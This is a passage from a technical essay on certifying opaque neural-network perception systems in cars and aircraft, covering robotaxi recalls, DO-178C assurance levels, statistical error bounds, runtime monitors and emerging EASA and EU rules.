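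Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. This pattern fits a systematic error shared by the whole fleet, although Waymo does not say whether the cars encountered the same closures.

Part of the remedy is for the car to slow down when it detects a possible construction zone, instead of waiting until the detection is certain, so a doubtful detection does less harm.

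In two further recalls, the cars had detected the danger. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus but moved off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A lower miss rate would not have solved the flooded-lane problem, which fits Popov and colleagues' model, where badly handled dangers can outweigh overlooked ones. It might have helped with the school buses, because a car that stops for a bus could still stop detecting its signals.

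Waymo's software update for school buses may also have failed to fix the cause. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA opened a new investigation because most of the incidents occurred after the date of the remedy.

### What incident records leave out

These cases show how a perception error can cause harm, but not how often it does. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and nobody has published how often the software switched an object's class back and forth on those drives without consequences. Without that number, an engineer cannot calculate what share of such errors leads to a collision. The recall figures of 950 and 3,871 do not help either, because they count the systems that ran the software, not the errors.

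False detections are especially hard to find in accident records, because the resulting collision may look like another driver's fault. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking could explain some of these collisions, but so could inattentive drivers, and NTSB does not give a cause for each. The closest official example is Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, which concerns unexpected braking with another road user close behind. Cruise says one reason is that the car could respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead.

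Investigators also depend on what companies record and disclose. When Cruise's staff first met regulators, they relied on a video to show the dragging and did not explain it themselves. Poor internet connections interfered with the video in several meetings. Tesla did not submit its report of a November 2023 fatal crash until June 2024. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of similar crashes.

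Most of the records contain little about why the perception system was wrong. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but the companies entered "NR", for "not reported", in the recalls for the pedestrian's position, the utility pole and the unexpected braking. Cruise did the same in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, which concerns wrong predictions of how articulated vehicles move. Even the detailed report on Tempe does not explain why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The San Francisco accident is an exception. Koopman reports from Exponent's analysis that the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar, which helps to explain why the system got the pedestrian's position wrong.

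The accident and recall records make wrong outputs and their effects seem enough to understand an accident, partly because companies publish little else. The records are therefore somewhat biased toward black-box analysis. If the same gap in training caused several of these errors, readers could not tell from the public filings.

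## When an opaque network is accepted

Developers and regulators have to decide whether to put a network into service before anyone can explain its errors. The most detailed arguments come from aviation, where standards list what a developer must show at each assurance level.

### Level D: testing without tracing the weights

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, distinguishes between high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. In a workflow that Dmitriev and colleagues proposed in 2021, developers train the network before the software process begins, then give it, weights included, to the software team as the low-level requirements. A supplement to the standard already allows engineers to use mathematical models in a similar way, and a network suits this role because a programmer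 can turn its multiplications and additions directly into code.

Nobody can trace the weights to particular functions in this workflow either, but that now affects only the low-level requirements, for which the standard has no objectives at level D. The team still has to write high-level requirements in ordinary language, check that they are accurate and consistent, test the program against them in normal and abnormal conditions, and show that the tests cover every requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a team can meet all the level D objectives with standard methods, provided the network learns from labelled examples and its weights are frozen.

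This is a reasonable reading of the standard, but whether the weights pass depends on how the team classifies them. DO-178C has another category for files that change a program's behaviour without changing its code, such as configuration tables. Even at level D, the developer must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they do not put the weights in that category.

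A better justification is that the possible harm is small. At level D, the standard does not require tracing low-level requirements even for hand-written software, so a network gets no exemption.

### Level C: two networks and a monitor

The objectives for low-level requirements do apply at level C. In a 2023 project, Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. By their count, they met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network model instead of the final code on aircraft hardware. For the other five, they relied on the system's design, in which a monitor compares the outputs of two dissimilar networks. These five include tracing the low-level requirements and showing that the tests cover them, neither of which is possible for an opaque network.

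Each network needs to meet only level D, because aviation practice allows a lower assurance level for redundant components if they are independent enough. The level C argument therefore includes the level D argument and adds the assumption that the two networks seldom make the same mistake. The experiment with the two sign detectors did not measure how often they did so.

Dmitriev and colleagues replace part of the missing trail by tagging each image with the written requirements it represents, such as a particular airport, type of weather or distance, so that a reviewer can count the images for each requirement. Of the 552 images in their example, 96 are tagged as fog and only 48 as snow. A reviewer cannot tell from the weights whether the network copes with snow, and the tags do not show what it learned from those 48 images, but they do show that there are few examples of snow.

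### A statistical guarantee as an explanation

Cima and colleagues argue that a frozen network already has a complete explanation in its weights and the order of its calculations. However, no person can follow millions of steps. A useful explanation has to suit the time and expertise of the person who receives it, who may be a regulator, a designer, a pilot or an accident investigator.

For regulators and designers, they propose a different explanation of the system. The developers define the operating domain, show that their images represent it, and train and test the network in a controlled process. Statistical theory then provides a limit of the form:

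average error in service < average error measured in development + ε

The margin ε shrinks as the data grows. A pilot can judge whether the images represent real flying, and a machine-learning specialist can check the mathematics. The analysis should also show how likely the network is to miss an aircraft or report one that is not there. Cima and colleagues regard all of this together as an explanation of why the system works.

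Cima and colleagues also claim that this explanation is stronger than any available for complex human decisions. Authorities license pilots without being able to inspect their brains, and rely on training and checklists instead. But Cima and colleagues acknowledge that people can generally make correct decisions in situations outside their training, or at least explain their thinking. The statistical limit does not apply outside the operating domain. This weakens the comparison between a pilot's licence and a network's test results.

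The limit helps a regulator who wants to know how often the network will miss an aircraft, but not an investigator who wants to know why it missed a particular one. Cima and colleagues accept this and want separate explanations of individual outputs, so that developers can correct systematic errors and investigators can examine accidents.

Even for the regulator, the limit depends on a correct description of the operating domain. Cima and colleagues retell what they call a folklore story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the time of day instead of tanks. The detector would have passed its test if the test images had the same flaw as the training images. Requiring every time of day to appear equally often with and without a tank would have prevented the error, but only if someone had thought to consider the time of day.

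Cima and colleagues therefore use explanation methods such as saliency maps to look for signs that the network uses its data in an unintended way, but they warn that applying these methods blindly can create false confidence. Their position is closer to their critics' than the phrase "statistics instead of explanation" suggests.

### What opacity hides

The critics mainly worry that opacity hides failure modes and makes them harder to repair. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) estimated how much opacity interferes with the methods that ISO 26262 recommends for car software by calculating the share that remains usable. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of the others.

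| What the developers have | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| A specification, but software they cannot interpret | 26% | 97% |
| Software they can interpret, but no specification | 50% | 52% |

Opacity hardly affects testing but rules out about three quarters of the verification methods, such as inspections, in which engineers read through the software. Salay and Czarnecki point out that someone who could read a pedestrian detector's logic might find mistakes even without a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian is. However, their figures measure how well networks fit a process designed for ordinary software, not how much more dangerous a network becomes when nobody can inspect it. The 97 per cent is also too high for many perception networks, because their developers have no complete specification either.

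Pavlitska and colleagues list opacity as a risk in its own right and add that the driver may not realise that anything is wrong. They therefore set the goal of enabling engineers to monitor and trace perception failures. An attacker could also exploit opacity to cause misclassifications that nobody can trace. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge, however, that opacity is only indirectly hazardous. A wrong output causes the crash, and opacity makes it less likely that someone finds the error beforehand.

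The National Academies are concerned about networks taking shortcuts, such as relying on snow to recognise a bear. They want networks to come with tools that show which parts of an image led to an output. They also suggest that testers change the background and see whether the output changes. This can reveal a shortcut without access to the network's internals, but testers must first suspect which details might mislead the network.

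The National Academies also conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they neglect rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions. This objection is about errors more than opacity, since an interpretable network that failed on the same rare images would be no safer on the road.

Developers can improve an opaque network without knowing why it fails. In the experiment with the head-position network, retraining on randomly chosen new images brought most of the improvement. If developers don't know the cause of a particular error, however, they can't be sure that they have removed it.

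### The dispute over monitors

If nobody can explain a network, engineers might limit the damage it can do. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for drones, describes a way to do this. A complex function flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks that the aircraft stays within safe limits. If the aircraft does not, a switch hands control to a simple recovery function. Because the monitor, switch and recovery function are dependable, the complex function can be assured less rigorously. An appendix applies the same design to a human pilot, with a monitor that takes over to keep the aircraft from flying into the ground.

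Cima and colleagues report that EASA does not recognise this standard as an acceptable means of compliance. One objection is that the recovery function needs a safe state to return to. A car or a taxiing aircraft can brake to a standstill, but stopping on a motorway or a runway may be more dangerous than continuing. Unnecessary stops also disrupt other traffic, so airlines and air traffic controllers may not accept them.

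The monitor may also have to be as complex as the network. Cima and colleagues argue that developers could then probably build a more reliable system by putting the effort into the network itself. The switch can also cause new problems. They cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this type of safety design, triggered by maintenance and safety testing.

Finally, even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures. If it correctly shut down a traffic detector every ten minutes, it would prevent misleading outputs, but the pilot would have little use for the detector.

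Still, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Cima and colleagues describe a 2020 system in which a network finds the runway's centre line and guides a taxiing aircraft along it. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course. This check does not interpret images, because the runway's position is already known. The monitor also compares the network with a conventional vision algorithm and checks for unfamiliar images, although the designers do not trust this last check to enforce safety.

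The objection that a monitor may be as complex as the network is convincing for the traffic detector, because there may be no other onboard source for the other aircraft's position. It is much weaker for detecting a runway at a known location. Similarly, it is weaker for detecting railway track, whose route the operator knows, than for detecting obstacles such as fallen trees, whose positions are not known in advance.

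Cima and colleagues rely on a monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs, because their statistical guarantee holds only for inputs that resemble the development data.

Checks for unfamiliar objects can also fail. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features it needs for its task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in features the network has not learned, the check may not recognise it as new. Developers can test the check on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but they cannot know before deployment whether these resemble the ones the system will encounter.

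The main dispute is whether a monitor should lower the assurance level the network must meet. Dmitriev and colleagues' level C design depends on this reduction, because it uses a monitor to compare two networks so that each needs to meet only level D. Cima and colleagues oppose lowering the level for systems like the traffic detector, but they leave open whether future work could find a way to give monitors some credit.

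### A detector that has seen every runway

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, make the most direct case for accepting an opaque network. They argue that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly for authorities to certify each one, and that allowing only interpretable networks would sacrifice performance that could improve safety. Explanations may help developers find errors, but they think certification should depend on how well the complete system performs, as it does for hardware. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft.

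Durand and colleagues use the example of a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. It returns the positions of the runway's four corners and the uncertainty of each position. Conventional software tracks the corners from image to image and calculates the aircraft's position. A health monitor then checks whether this is the expected runway, whether the corners form a plausible shape and whether the calculated position has suddenly jumped. The aircraft also has satellite and radio guidance. They grade a missed runway as a major failure, which leads to level C and a target of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

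Durand and colleagues train the network on every runway where they expect the aircraft to land. These runways, which include those at the 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline serves and at the alternates for diversions, account for 80 per cent of the development data. Developers usually try to avoid overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples so closely that it performs badly on anything else. The researchers call their approach "healthy" overfitting, because the aircraft will not use unfamiliar runways in normal service, although light, weather and viewing angle will still vary.

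A separate team keeps the test images so that developers cannot tune the network to them. The test set contains 3,488 real images from nine flights, and no landing has images in both the training and test sets. Nine flights provide very little evidence about whether the network meets a target of 10⁻⁴. Demonstrating that directly would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the failure probability in simulation. An algorithm selects positions on the approach, uses each result to locate the boundary between success and failure, and weights the failures by how often each position is expected to occur in service. In the example, the estimate is 5.8×10⁻³, 58 times the target. They had stopped the algorithm early, after 33 iterations, to show what a developer could do with a network that fails to meet the target.

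One option is to narrow the operating domain. By one estimate, the detector would meet the target if the aircraft used it only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. Under the assumed distribution of distances, this excludes about 18 per cent of positions, where the aircraft still has its other guidance. Another option is to improve the network, in which case the test team may describe the general conditions in which it failed but must not give the developers the images themselves.

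The example demonstrates a procedure but does not show that the detector is safe. The simulation varied only the distance and the angle of descent, so it did not cover low sun or heavy rain. Each test point was also a single position, while the target applies to a whole approach with many similar images. As with the airport signs, the failure probability for a single position may differ greatly from that for a whole approach if the network's misses persist from one image to the next.

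### What makes a function narrow

These arguments suggest that an opaque network is acceptable for a narrow function, but "narrow" can mean several things. The table compares four uses.

| Condition | Airport sign warning | Runway detector | Traffic detector on an aircraft that flies itself | Network that steers a car from camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few outputs | a box and a class for each sign | four corners for each runway | a box and a class for each aircraft | one steering angle |
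| Truth that testers can check | yes | yes | yes, if they know where the other aircraft are | only in part, because many angles may be acceptable |
| Bounded domain | signs on airport taxiways | known runways | daylight and good visibility, but any aircraft | all permitted roads |
| Frozen weights | yes | yes | yes | possible |
| Tolerable severity | minor | major | catastrophic | possibly fatal |
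| Independent barrier | the pilot | other guidance and a health monitor | none assumed | depends on the car |

The number of outputs is the least useful condition. The steering network has only one output but is the hardest to analyse, and a driverless train's obstacle detector may need only a yes-or-no output. Having few outputs helps only if testers can say what each output should have been.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), shows how developers can correct an opaque network's errors when they already know the correct outputs. Its networks advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, given numbers such as its distance and direction. A table already specifies the correct advice for each combination of values, but the tables for the full collision-avoidance system are too large for current aircraft computers. A small network can reproduce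 at least 97 per cent of the entries in a simplified version. The developers check every entry and store those the network gets wrong in a short list, which the computer consults first. The combined system is then correct for every entry, even though nobody can interpret the network.

This works because the table has a limited number of entries, though the check covers only the listed values, not those between them. Such a check is not possible for a camera. The runway-sign classifier takes small colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, but the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits, and no table gives the correct output for each. For a perception network, checkable truth can only mean that testers can establish the right answer for a representative sample. This is fairly easy for runways because surveyors can measure where the corners are. For other aircraft, testers need independent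 position data or careful annotations.

A bounded domain helps only if the system can detect when it has left that domain. An aircraft can compare its position with a list of approved runways, but weather that the training data did not cover is harder to recognise. The National Academies warn that if a network is used to check whether the system is inside its domain, that check will sometimes be wrong too. Restrictions on place, time or distance are therefore usually easier to enforce than restrictions on what an image looks like.

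Freezing the weights keeps the test results valid, because the network in service is the one the testers examined. But the National Academies expect many systems to encounter objects that did not exist or that nobody considered during development. Developers then have to collect new data, retrain the network and test it again. Freezing the weights therefore suits runways, which change slowly, better than city streets. Cima and colleagues list retraining after certification among the questions they have not yet addressed.

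The last two conditions can partly compensate for each other. A minor hazard may need no barrier beyond an attentive pilot, while a more serious one needs a barrier that works when the network fails. That barrier must not depend on the same images as the network, or on people who pay less attention because the network usually works. A bounded function with clear outputs can still be unacceptable if a single missed detection could kill someone and nothing else would prevent the death.

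How narrow a network's function is therefore depends partly on the vehicle, as the different grades for the traffic detector's two uses show. Anyone who claims that a network is safe for a narrow function also has to specify who or what acts on its output.

### Networks that steer directly from images

Cima and colleagues recommend giving the network the smallest possible task, so the network in their traffic detector processes only single images. They contrast this with an "end-to-end" design, in which a network receives camera images and moves the aircraft's control surfaces itself.

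Most of the failure modes in a perception FMEA do not apply to a network that returns only a steering angle, because there is no bounding box to match with a pedestrian and no class to check. Testers can call an angle wrong if it would take the car off the road, as when the DAVE-2 network steered towards the guardrail. But in ordinary traffic several angles may be safe, and the best one depends on where the car is going. If the car passes a pedestrian at a safe distance, testers can't tell from the angle whether the network responded to the pedestrian or would have steered the same way on an empty road.

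Engineers can still analyse the system from outside, but only at the level of the vehicle. STPA, which covers commands that come too late or last too long, suits a steering network better than a list of missed and false detections does. Testing becomes harder because testers have to look for dangerous manoeuvres in whole drives, and serious ones may be too rare to measure. Engineers also cannot use a confirmation rule that requires several matching detections when the network does not output detections.

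Developers can also train the network to report objects. These reports help only if they describe what determines the steering, which cannot be assumed. A network might correctly report a cyclist and still steer as if the road were empty.

A reasonable argument for end-to-end networks is that they avoid the interfaces between components, where information can get lost. A network that learned to steer from whole sequences of images would not have had the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions in Tempe, although it might have made other mistakes. The case against end-to-end networks is mainly that they can be harder to prove safe than systems with separate components, even if they drive better.

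An independent barrier, such as an obstacle detector that can apply the brakes, matters even more for steering networks. Testers can check the detector's outputs whatever the steering network does. The safety case then depends on whether the detector works when the steering network fails and whether stopping is safe.

### What current rules require

Pavlitska and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars. ISO published this specification in 2024 to supplement the older car standards. It recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. Pavlitska and colleagues write that it directly addresses a lack of explainability, but they do not mark it as covering this topic in their comparison of standards.

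They also write that the EU AI Act requires transparency, robustness and human oversight for high-risk uses such as automated driving. The version adopted in 2024 requires that users be able to interpret a high-risk system's output and use it appropriately, but it does not apply this requirement directly to cars, aircraft and trains covered by the EU's safety laws for those vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirement into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to streamlining some of the Act's rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

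In aviation, EASA is preparing its own rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will adapt these standards to particular areas of aviation. Public comment on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to the comments, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports. In June 2026, EASA also extended its guidance to more advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

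EASA's earlier guidance defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable and relevant information about how a system reaches its results. It does not require developers to trace individual weights. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the 2023 edition has no equivalent of DO-178C's objectives for tracing low-level requirements or showing that tests cover them. According to Christensen and colleagues, the guidance instead requires limits on the network's error on new data, tests against written requirements, and evidence that the network behaves stably throughout its operating domain. Durand and colleagues add that EASA considers an estimated failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

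There is also still no international standard for developing such systems. A joint group from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working on one, now called ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. Christensen and colleagues use its earlier name, AS6983, and still describe it as forthcoming in 2026. Until the group finishes, developers who want to certify a network have to fit it into standards written for ordinary software, as Dmitriev and colleagues did, or agree on additional evidence with the authority.
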